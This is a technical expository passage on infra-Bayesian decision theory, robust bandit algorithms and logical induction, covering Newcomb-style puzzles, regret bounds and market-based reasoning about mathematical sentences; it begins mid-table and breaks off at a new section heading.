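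| Policy | Environment with one-boxing predicted | Environment with two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $10 | Nirvana | $10 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | $1 | $1 |

The worst case for any policy is always an environment in which the prediction is right, so the agent one-boxes.

This can look like cheating, since the designer could have excluded the wrong predictions by hand. A later version of the theory, presented in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, does almost exactly that. It lets the probabilities in a hypothesis sum to less than 1, as in a semimeasure, and interprets the missing probability as the chance of a logical contradiction. A history in which the agent acts against a perfect prediction stops there. It adds nothing to the agent's expected loss, so it is never the worst case.

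The construction is still useful because it works for an agent that must learn which problem it faces. If an agent has this hypothesis and meets Newcomb's problem repeatedly, it must converge to one-boxing to keep its regret low. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards how good each action is, have no such guarantee. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by James Bell and colleagues that these agents may never settle on the best policy when the environment responds to the policy.

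Two other puzzles separate the infra-Bayesian rule from both older theories. In one, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who can predict the owner sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not if both are true. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites, and loses $10,990 on average. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that the house has no termites, but an infra-Bayesian refuses.

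In the other puzzle, counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing once the coin has landed heads. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the value of the tails branch. Paying is consistent only with the environment in which the predictor expected payment, which is worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Refusing is consistent only with the environment in which he expected refusal, which is worth nothing, so the agent pays.

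### Predictions that nobody can test

The method fails on one version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1 million in the second if and only if he expects the agent to take only that box when it sees the box is full. The best policy is to take only the second box when it is full, which earns $1 million.

But the hypothesis also contains an environment in which the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes and so left the second one empty. An agent in that environment never sees a full box, so it never gets the chance to rule the environment out by contradicting the prediction. Its worst case is an empty box whatever it plans to do with a full one, so it has no reason to prefer the policy that would earn the million.

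*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* identifies a condition, pseudocausality, under which the method works. Roughly, a policy must do as well as the best policy if the two agree in every situation the first can lead to. The transparent boxes violate this, because an agent that would take both boxes if it saw a full one can face an empty box, act exactly as the best policy would there, and still end up poorer. When the condition holds and the agent cares enough about future rounds, a policy that is best under the hypothesis is also best in the real problem.

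Adding a little noise fixes the example. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the box 1% of the time when he expects two-boxing. An agent that would take only the full box then has a 1% chance in each round of exposing a wrong prediction. The chance that wrong predictions go unexposed for 500 rounds is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Over enough rounds, the best policy under the hypothesis is again to take only the full box.

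Self-modification is a harder case of self-reference because the agent has to reason about itself without a perfect model of itself. An incomplete hypothesis about its own future behavior might be enough, but Kosoy described this application on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a research program.

### Two experiments with slot machines

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one of several arms and sees only that arm's reward.

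In the interval bandit, arm 1 pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism chooses new probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 40 cents per round. Each Bayesian agent in the experiment was certain that each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range, and some of these agents picked arm 1. Always pulling arm 1 can earn as much as 50 cents less per round on average than the better arm, compared with at most 30 cents less for arm 2.

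This is a weak test of Bayesian reasoning. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also have picked arm 2, which has the higher average. They argue that the intervals alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use.

The trap bandit shows more clearly how much reward an agent can lose by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better and Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. It therefore learns which arm gives rewards more often and then avoids that arm.

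| Actual chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always pick the arm with the highest expected reward. A Bayesian agent that explored more, by acting on hypotheses drawn at random according to their probabilities, did little better when it had the wrong prior. Its catastrophe rate was 0.645.

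In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, without needing to know how common risky worlds were. In mostly safe worlds it did far worse, with a median regret of 39.6. Each pull of the worse arm in those worlds lowers expected reward by 0.4, so the agent chose that arm 99 times in a typical run.

The Bayesian's bad prior also had to be very wrong for it to fail. The regret figures imply that in a risky world the trap goes off on 1% of pulls, which reduces the reward by an average of 10 per pull. A Bayesian who knew which arm had the higher reward would avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world were above 4%, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. An agent with no idea whether the world was risky could have started with a probability of 50% and been just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian.

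### Robust bandits

In these experiments, Aryal and colleagues told the agent which intervals or which kinds of world were possible. A robust bandit is a problem in which the agent has to learn this for itself. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define it as a game. An adversary first picks a true hypothesis from a known class, without revealing it. The hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to each arm. Each round then has three steps:

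1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in the credal set for that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution and gets a known reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

An arm's value is its lowest expected reward under the true hypothesis. If V* is the value of the best arm, the learner's regret after T rounds is

T × V* − (expected total reward).

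The learner has to do nearly as well as someone who knew the true hypothesis but not what the adversary would do within its limits.

The usual way to drop realizability is instead to give an agnostic guarantee, which makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy in some class on what actually happened. Suppose the true hypothesis is the interval bandit, and the adversary always sets arm 1 to 0.7 and arm 2 to 0.4. V* is 0.4, so a learner who stays with arm 2 has no regret in the robust sense. Its agnostic regret is 0.3 per round, because arm 1 would have yielded 0.7.

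With only a few arms, a learner can have both guarantees. Kosoy and Pathak note that a standard algorithm called Exp3 achieves low regret in robust bandits with finitely many arms. Exp3 keeps trying every arm but increasingly favors those that have given high rewards, and its average reward approaches that of the best single arm, whatever the adversary does. In the interval bandit, its average reward would eventually be at least about 0.4, and about 0.7 if arm 1 kept yielding that much. Aryal and colleagues defend their agent's policy of never switching by arguing that arm 1 might stop yielding rewards once the agent relied on it. But Exp3 would move back if that happened, so occasional exploration would sacrifice very little reward in a long run.

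The robust benchmark becomes more useful when there are too many strategies to try. Agnostic regret in bandits grows with the square root of the number of strategies the learner is compared against, so a million strategies multiply it by a thousand, and for some infinite classes no guarantee is possible. A learner that knows something about how the arms are related can do better.

Kosoy and Pathak study a class of problems in which arms and average outcomes are related linearly. Suppose a company repeatedly decides how to divide its advertising between two products. One hypothesis might specify expected total sales as a linear function of that division, but not how many of those sales come from a region with low profit margins. The company has to learn the function and allow for the least profitable mix of regions. In the formal version, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward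 is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that link the arm to the average outcome.

Their simpler algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. The ellipsoid starts small. The learner works in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each arm, find the lowest reward among the outcomes inside the ellipsoid, and choose the arm for which this is highest. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome for some arm, choose that arm instead.
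2. Play the chosen arm for n rounds and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

Since the ellipsoid starts small, the learner tends to overrate unfamiliar arms and so tries them. If the average outcome falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward was at least as good as expected, and within about 1/√n per round of V*. If it falls outside, the whole block may have been wasted, but each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by a constant factor, so this happens only about log n times. The total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n. Choosing n near T^(2/3) makes the regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

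A better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes have strayed far enough from the ellipsoid, which lowers the regret to about √T. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. Over a million rounds, the change reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can achieve regret of a lower order than √T, because the class includes a standard bandit problem with that lower bound.

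Kosoy had already proved a √T bound for a larger class, but gave no efficient way to compute the learner's choices. The new learner runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size and the number of rounds.

Small changes to the class remove this efficiency. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations are slightly more complicated. No polynomial-time method then exists unless P = NP. The simplex case is a natural one because the set of all probability distributions over a finite list is a simplex. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which this planning step is easy but learning is still hard.

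The only new situation the learner faces is picking a new arm, since its choices don't change which arms are available later. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a broader setting that includes simple forms of reinforcement learning, but gave no efficient algorithms.

### Is the pessimism justified?

Not knowing how something will turn out is no reason to expect it to turn out badly. An infra-Bayesian can answer that the pessimism applies only within each hypothesis, and that the agent can still put ordinary prior weights on several hypotheses and average their guarantees. Suppose an action has a guaranteed reward of 0.6 under a hypothesis with weight 0.9, but only 0.1 under another with weight 0.1. The action is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55. If the agent had Knightian uncertainty between the two hypotheses instead of weights, the action would be worth 0.1. An agent with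 weights can also stop planning for a disaster as evidence accumulates for hypotheses that rule it out.

But someone has to decide which uncertainties get weights. In the trap bandit, Aryal and colleagues gave weights to the two possible positions of the better arm but not to the two kinds of world. If they had also given weights to the kinds of world, their agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian. That choice made the difference between a regret of 39.6 and one of 0.4 in mostly safe worlds, so it matters as much as the choice of a prior.

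The pessimism also helps the theory handle predictors. Ingrid avoids Omega's bets because she assumes the worst about how Omega will respond to her policy. The Nirvana trick works only because a worst case never includes infinite reward. An agent that used some average of the best and worst cases would be drawn towards the impossible environments in which it surprises a perfect predictor. A less pessimistic rule than maximin would therefore need another way to handle predictors.

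A more serious weakness is that the guarantees allow foolish behavior when the environment is more favorable than the worst case. Suppose an agent's best hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.4 per round, but the environment yields 0.7. The agent could lose 0.3 per round by taking an action that it has every reason to think harmful, and its regret would still be zero. A sensibly designed algorithm is unlikely to do this, but low regret alone doesn't rule it out.

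### Hypotheses that are true as far as they go

Like other theories that use credal sets, infra-Bayesianism still needs a weak form of realizability, meaning that at least one of the agent's hypotheses must be a true, though possibly incomplete, description of the environment. That hypothesis must also be informative, because "anything can happen" is always true but guarantees only the worst possible reward.

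Kosoy and Pathak's learner has no prior over its hypotheses, because its regret bound holds for every hypothesis in the class. To get such a bound, it considers only linear hypotheses. An agent meant for any environment would need hypotheses of unlimited complexity, and it couldn't learn all of them equally fast. The obvious solution is to give more weight to simpler partial descriptions. This would be a universal prior over properties of the world instead of whole worlds, and it would again depend on the choice of machine.

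The regret bounds also assume that the agent can recover from early mistakes. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and its two hypotheses disagree about which is which. No policy has low regret under both hypotheses, whether they are complete or partial.

### What happens with the digits of pi

A partial hypothesis can also leave open the result of a calculation that the agent has no time to do, such as finding the digit at position 10^50 of pi. Unlike a Bayesian, the agent then doesn't have to be certain of the right digit. But if the hypothesis allows every digit, the agent's lower expectation for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7 is zero. It won't pay even one cent for the ticket, although 10 cents seems a fair price.

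A hypothesis that about a tenth of the digits in some long stretch are 7s would help with bets on the whole stretch. The agent would pay nearly 10 cents each for a bundle of tickets covering every digit, because even in the worst case, nearly a tenth of them would win. It would still pay nothing for a ticket on a single digit, because the hypothesis allows that digit to be anything.

The basic theory also does not explain how an agent's beliefs should change as it calculates further, or how its confidence in one mathematical claim should limit its confidence in another. Kosoy's later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, gives agents beliefs about the results of computations, but it needs a prior over those results.

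## Logical induction

A reasoner can find the digit of pi at position 10^50 by calculation alone, but the calculation is very long. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how a reasoner can assign probabilities before such a calculation ends and improve them as it thinks. The paper keeps the Dutch book argument but only requires the reasoner, called a logical inductor, to avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers who have limited time to find their bets.

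A computer program could instead act only on what it can prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses agents of this kind, which either prove a statement within a time budget or don't. They can't distinguish an unproved statement that is almost certainly true from one that is almost certainly false.

### Sentences as shares

The theory treats each mathematical sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 10 cents for "the digit of pi at position 10^50 is a 7" represents a probability of 10%.

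A program called the deductive process slowly outputs theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has output every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. A reasoner could copy this list, giving listed theorems a probability of 1 and everything else 0. Its probabilities for provable sentences would all eventually be right, but the aim is to have good probabilities long before the proofs appear.

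The reasoner's opponents are traders. A trader is a program that computes, on each day n, how many shares of each sentence it will buy or sell at any given prices. Its running time must be bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵.

Many sentences stay unsettled for a very long time, and some forever. In the meantime, the theory values shares in them separately in every plausible world. A plausible world labels each sentence true or false, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every published theorem true. It may contain contradictions that the published theorems don't yet rule out. Early on, for instance, the digit at position 10^50 is both a 3 and a 7 in some plausible worlds.

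A trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed level in any plausible world but can rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process outputs this theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market.

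Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process has published "A or B", at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat this forever.

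### Setting prices against every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day, a trading firm pools the strategies of many traders, and a market maker then picks prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

To list all the polynomial-time traders, the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Trader k joins the firm on day k. The algorithm also gives traders budgets. A trader with a budget of $b has its trades scaled down whenever they could make it lose more than $b in some plausible world. Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good strategy needs, the firm includes each trader once for every whole number of dollars. It multiplies all the trades of trader k with budget b by

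2^(−k−b).

The most the firm can lose is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2.

The market maker sees the firm's strategy before setting prices. When there is only one sentence to price, defensive forecasting solves the same problem by searching for a price at which Skeptic doesn't bet. When there are several, the orders for one sentence can depend on the prices of the others, so searching for one price at a time may fail.

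For example, let X and Y be two sentences with prices x and y in dollars. One trader buys y + 0.2 − x shares of X, or sells if this number is negative, so it stops trading when X costs 20 cents more than Y. Another buys 1 − x − y shares of Y, or sells if this number is negative, so it stops when the two prices add up to $1. If Y starts at 50 cents, the search sets X to 70 cents so that the first trader stops trading. It then sets Y to 30 cents for the second trader, X to 50 cents for the first, and Y back to 50 cents for the second. These steps repeat forever, although neither trader would trade if X cost 60 cents and Y cost 40 cents.

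Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices always exist. Any continuous rule that sends each point of a cube to a point in the same cube leaves at least one point where it was. Here a point is a list of prices, each between 0 and 1. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy and lowers it by the number the firm would sell, but keeps it between 0 and 1. At a point that doesn't move, the firm can only buy shares at $1 or sell them at $0, and it can't profit from these trades in any world.

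The theorem applies only if the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, so the algorithm allows only continuous strategies. The exact solution may include prices that no computer can write down, so the market maker tries lists of fractions one by one until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world, and therefore less than $1 over all days.

No trader exploits the market, because the firm's profit cannot exceed $1. If some trader did exploit it, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit and could lose at most $2 on everyone else, so its own profit would also be unlimited.

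By the same argument, trader k with a budget of $b can never make more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars once it has joined the firm. With a budget of $5, the limit is about $98,000 for trader 10 and about 10^32 dollars for trader 100.

Conversely, any logical inductor has the same prices as some market that contains all the polynomial-time traders and one extra participant. At the inductor's prices, the extra participant takes the other side of every trade the others make, so supply matches demand. Because no polynomial-time trader exploits these prices, the traders can be given budgets that keep their total gain finite. The extra participant's losses are then finite too, and it never runs out of money.

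### Learning ahead of the proofs

All the main results follow from the criterion itself, so they apply to every logical inductor. Each proof shows that if the prices lacked some good property, a trader could make unlimited money from the defect.

First, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one.

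The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. If the price of a provable sentence settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the process had published the proof and gain 5 cents on each. Similar trades force the price of every refutable sentence to 0, and the price of "A or B" to the sum of the prices of A and B when the two are provably incompatible.

Logical inductors learn patterns, which makes them better than a reasoner who merely copies the list of theorems, even though both get the provable sentences right in the limit. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this as a general rule. The sentence "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" is still provable for each particular input n, because running the program settles it, but the proof might take a billion days to appear. The inductor's price for this sentence on day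 n nevertheless tends to $1 as n grows.

To see why, suppose the price on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share, wait however long it took for the proof to appear, collect at least 10 cents of profit, and then buy another. It would never have more than $1 at risk. The trader needs to write down the sentences quickly, but doesn't need to be able to prove them.

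The inductor also learns how sentences are related. In the same example, the prices on day n of "the output for n is 0", "the output for n is 1" and "the output for n is 2" eventually sum to about $1, even if the inductor cannot predict which output is correct.

### A fair price for a hard digit

For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a trader can easily write down the sentence "the digit of pi at position 10^n is a 7", but every known method of calculating the digit takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, and no polynomial-time strategy, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different share of 7s, then the sequence is what Garrabrant and colleagues call pseudorandom. They prove that the inductor's price for the nth sentence of such a sequence on day n tends to 10 cents.

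Suppose instead that the price were 8 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy a share on such a day, wait until the process settled the sentence, and then buy again the next time the price was low. The trader's purchases form one of the subsequences that the assumption covers, so about a tenth of its shares pay $1, and it gains at least 2 cents per share on average. If the price were too high, the trader could sell shares instead.

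This answer seemed sensible from the start, but a coherent Bayesian can't give it. The inductor would also pay almost 10 cents for a ticket on a particular digit, which an infra-Bayesian with no information about that digit wouldn't do. As the deductive process settles each digit, the price of its sentence moves to $1 or zero.

The theorem assumes that the digits are pseudorandom, which is unproved, though hard to doubt. It is also a result about a limit, so it can't guarantee the price of any single sentence. The price for position 10^50 on day 50 could still be far from 10 cents.

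The inductor is calibrated because a similar trade would otherwise exploit it. Suppose the price of the day's sentence is between 79 and 81 cents on infinitely many days, and every sentence is eventually settled. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If the limit were 90%, a trader could buy on those days and gain at least 9 cents per share on average. This result holds for every sequence of sentences that a program can list quickly, whereas Dawid's Bayesian is certain of being calibrated only according to her own prior.

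However, the share of true sentences may never converge. Suppose the first sentence on a list is true if some hard-to-compute digit of pi is even. The next ten are all true if a second such digit is even and all false otherwise, the next hundred depend in the same way on a third digit, and the next thousand on a fourth. If nobody can predict the digits, the right probability for each sentence is 50%, and the inductor's prices tend to 50%. But if the fourth digit is even, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and forecasts of 50% are far too low on average. The next group may then pull the share of true sentences far below 50%. In such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues can rule out a lasting bias only for selections of sentences spaced far enough apart that a fast program can determine whether each one is true before the inductor must price the next.

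### Betting on its own prices

Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor can be a program. Arithmetic can describe programs, so some of the sentences to which the inductor assigns probabilities are about its own probabilities. In the long run, its estimates of these probabilities become accurate. For example, when n is large, if its probability for some sentence on day n is clearly above 70%, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that this probability is above 70%.

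Such claims can also be paradoxical. Using the logician Kurt Gödel's method, one can write a sentence for each day that means "my price today is below 80 cents". If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader can pay 60 cents for a share that pays $1. If the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader can sell a worthless share for 90 cents. If a trader could buy at every price below 80 cents and sell at every other price, the market maker could not set a price at which the trader did nothing.

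Requiring traders to be continuous removes the problem. For example, a continuous trader might buy one share at 79 cents or less and sell one at 81 cents or more. Between those prices, its order would change steadily from buying to selling, reaching zero at 80 cents. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, this trader would gain at least 21 cents on each of them. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, it would gain at least 81 cents on each. Other traders use narrower ranges, so the price must tend to 80 cents.

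The price can't settle at exactly 80 cents, because the sentence would then be false every day and a trader could sell the share at a large profit. It must keep moving between values just below 80 cents and values at or just above it. The fraction of days on which the sentence is true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, and no polynomial-time trader can find a lasting bias in the price. Defensive forecasts hover around 50% in the same way against the contrary Reality.

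In the long run, the inductor's current price for a sentence also matches its current expectation of any later price. If it expected the sentence to cost 70 cents next week but sold it for 60 today, a trader could buy now and sell later.

A related result is self-trust. Roughly, even if the inductor now assigns a sentence a low probability, the probability it assigns conditional on its own price for the sentence exceeding 95 cents at some later date is at least about 95%. If this conditional probability were lower, a trader could profit by buying a bet on the sentence now that counts only if the price later exceeds 95 cents, and then selling the sentence at that higher price.

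The inductor withholds this trust where it would be a mistake. An example is the sentence "my price next week will be below 80 cents". Conditional on next week's price being exactly 80 cents, the sentence is false, and the inductor gives it a probability near zero. Conditional on the price being extremely close to 80 cents, the inductor gives it a probability of about 80%.

Gödel proved that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, if it is consistent. A logical inductor that learns from Peano arithmetic can still become confident in a limited form of the theory's consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor on day n gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols. But its probability that no such proof exists at any length stays strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms are compatible with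 either answer.

### Solomonoff's prior as a consequence

The price of an undecidable sentence, one that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, cannot tend to 0. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, spending at most $1 altogether. Since the sentence is never refuted, there is always a plausible world in which it is true and every share is worth $1. The trader's net worth in such worlds therefore grows without bound, which counts as exploiting the market under the criterion even though the trader never collects the money.

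Garrabrant and colleagues extend this argument to show that the limiting price of an undecidable sentence is at least C × 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive constant. Prices that satisfy the criterion therefore show a preference for simplicity, even though the criterion doesn't explicitly require one.

The inductor can also predict observations. Add to the language new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the axioms have no information, and let each represent one bit of data. For a string x, let P(x) be the limiting price of the sentence "the first bits are x". If M is Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, there is a positive constant C such that

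P(x) > C × M(x)

for every string x. The log loss of P therefore never exceeds Solomonoff's by more than −log2 C bits on any sequence. Conditioning a logical inductor on new axioms gives another logical inductor, so observations and theorems can be mixed in a single market.

The reverse is not true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no positive constant c satisfies M(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every string x. Let the bits encode the truth values of all arithmetical sentences. P gives positive probability to the set of labelings consistent with Peano arithmetic. M gives that set probability zero, because otherwise a randomized program could produce a complete and consistent labeling with positive probability, which is impossible. For the same reason, conditioning M on more and more axioms of arithmetic isn't a safe way to reason about mathematics. The joint probability of the axioms shrinks to zero,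 so the conditional probabilities may become unreliable.

The guarantee applies to the limit of the prices, but a computer can calculate only the price on a given day, so this computable method does not achieve what Putnam's argument ruled out.

The logical induction criterion is stated without a prior, and every market that meets it ends up at least as good as Solomonoff's universal prior, up to a constant. But the algorithm has to divide the firm's money among the traders, and money has much the same effect as prior probability. Suppose one trader puts 70 cents on a sentence and another puts 30 cents against it. At a price of 70 cents, the first can buy one share. The second sells it, and the 70 cents it receives plus its own 30 cents cover the $1 it may have to pay. So the price equals the first trader's fraction of their combined money.

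The order of the traders is also as arbitrary as the choice of universal machine. Moving a useful trader from position 10 to position 100 multiplies the bound on its profit by 2^90, so the market may take far longer to correct the mispricing that trader exploits. The order doesn't affect which limit theorems hold, just as Skeptic's weights in the betting game affect a test's power but not its validity.

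The choice of logical inductor can permanently affect the prices of undecidable sentences, since the criterion keeps these prices away from 0 and 1 but doesn't determine their exact values. The choice of universal predictor in Solomonoff's theory can also have a permanent effect. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

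A hypothesis in Solomonoff's Bayesian mixture has to predict the whole sequence, but a trader can exploit one kind of mistake and ignore everything else. For example, if a sentence and its double negation have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without estimating whether the sentence is true. This suits an agent that is smaller than its world, because it can use many traders that each handle a small part of the world.

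### No deadline for any guarantee

A logical inductor's prices can be nonsense over any finite stretch of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if someone changes the prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor. This is because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite time, which the criterion allows. Satisfying the criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent that will exist for only a million days has good beliefs. Von Mises's axioms have the same weakness, because they constrain only limiting frequencies and the randomness of infinite sequences, which finitely many outcomes don't affect.

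The algorithm itself can't go wrong so freely, because each trader's profit is bounded. But the bound is very loose. If trader 10, with its $5 budget, earns 2 cents a day from a mistake in the prices, the bound allows this to continue for almost 5 million days. For trader 100, it allows more than 10^33 days.

A better algorithm might learn faster, but no logical inductor for arithmetic has a computable bound on how long learning takes. Suppose a program could name, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a deadline after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a day on which its price misses one of these deadlines. If the sentence is provable, we would find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so we would find a missed deadline for some small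 margin. This would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

Each day's calculation is also far too slow to be practical. The market maker tries one list of fractional prices after another, checking each against every relevant way the sentences could be true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues present the algorithm, like Solomonoff's theory, as an ideal that practical methods might imitate. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, then using standard optimization methods to find approximate prices. They leave open whether this would work.

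The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who has seen all the instances of a general rule should approach certainty about the rule. A logical inductor fails this natural requirement even in the limit. Suppose that "the program never outputs 3 for input n" is provable for every n, but the general rule that the program never outputs 3 is not. The inductor promptly gives each instance a probability near 1 but never becomes certain of the rule. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can meet Gaifman's requirement if it also has a weak form of coherence in the limit and avoids certainty about unproved sentences.

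### Later versions of the market

Logical inductors end up obeying the laws of probability partly because the theory assumes classical logic. Every plausible world makes a sentence either true or false, so a share of a sentence and a share of its negation are always worth $1 together. The success of logical induction is therefore only weak evidence that a good reasoner must use classical logic or classical probability. Sam Eisenstat has formulated a version, not yet published, that uses intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is true or false. In his version, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1, but conditioning on "the sentence or its negation" restores ordinary probabilities.

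Market logic, which Abram Demski began to sketch in November 2025, starts with no logic. Traders exchange goods priced between $0 and $1, which needn't be sentences, and profit only by anticipating changes in price. Demski asks which exchanges a market maker could always accept without risk, and treats these as the rules of inference.

For example, a ticket that pays if tomorrow is rainy is always worth at least as much as one that pays if tomorrow is rainy and the morning is cloudy. A market maker can therefore safely accept the first in exchange for the second. This corresponds to the rule that "A and B" implies A. A dollar acts as "true", because no good is worth more. Selling a good short, with a dollar set aside to cover the debt, is worth $1 minus the good's price, so it acts as "not". Negation works the same way in Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, where truth comes in degrees between 0 and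 1. The proposal is a sketch without a complete algorithm, and it isn't yet clear which of the older theorems would still hold.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies the idea of a limited bookmaker to existing language models. It treats a model's probabilities for a finite list of claims as prices, and measures the model's incoherence by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee with a portfolio of at most one share in total. It then restricts the trader to limited classes of portfolios. If a model gives a claim a probability of 70% in one wording and 60% in another, a trader can buy half a share at the lower price and sell half a share at the higher one, for a guaranteed profit of 5 cents.

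This measure applies to the answers a system gives today, whereas the logical induction criterion applies only to an infinite sequence of prices. But someone has to supply the logical relations between the claims, which a logical inductor would learn on its own. A model could also get a perfect score with answers that are consistent but false, because the trader profits only from contradictions, not from facts about the world.

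### Choosing what to think about

A logical inductor has no way to focus on problems related to one question, as a mathematician does when working on a conjecture. It assigns probabilities to more and more sentences as traders bring them in, and users cannot direct it to the one that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program might allocate computing time, using a logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be relevant, but they have no theory of how that program should work.

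Decisions raise another problem, because an agent may need to consider what would follow if a false sentence were true. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if it were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. After the proof, every sentence follows from the theorem's negation, because a contradiction implies everything. A logical inductor's answers to such questions may be reasonable while the proof is still far off, but no theorem guarantees this. As the probability of the false sentence tends to zero, the probabilities conditional on it may become meaningless.

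An agent that knows its own program has to reason about a false sentence of arithmetic when it considers an action it won't take. If the program outputs "left", then "the program outputs right" is false, and the agent has to estimate what would happen if it were true. A logical inductor can predict the agent's choice and remain well calibrated about it, but its prices aren't guaranteed to be reliable for the option the agent rejects. Work on bounded inductive rationality changes the market so that traders bid on actions and lose reward when they are mistaken.

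## Bounded inductive rationality

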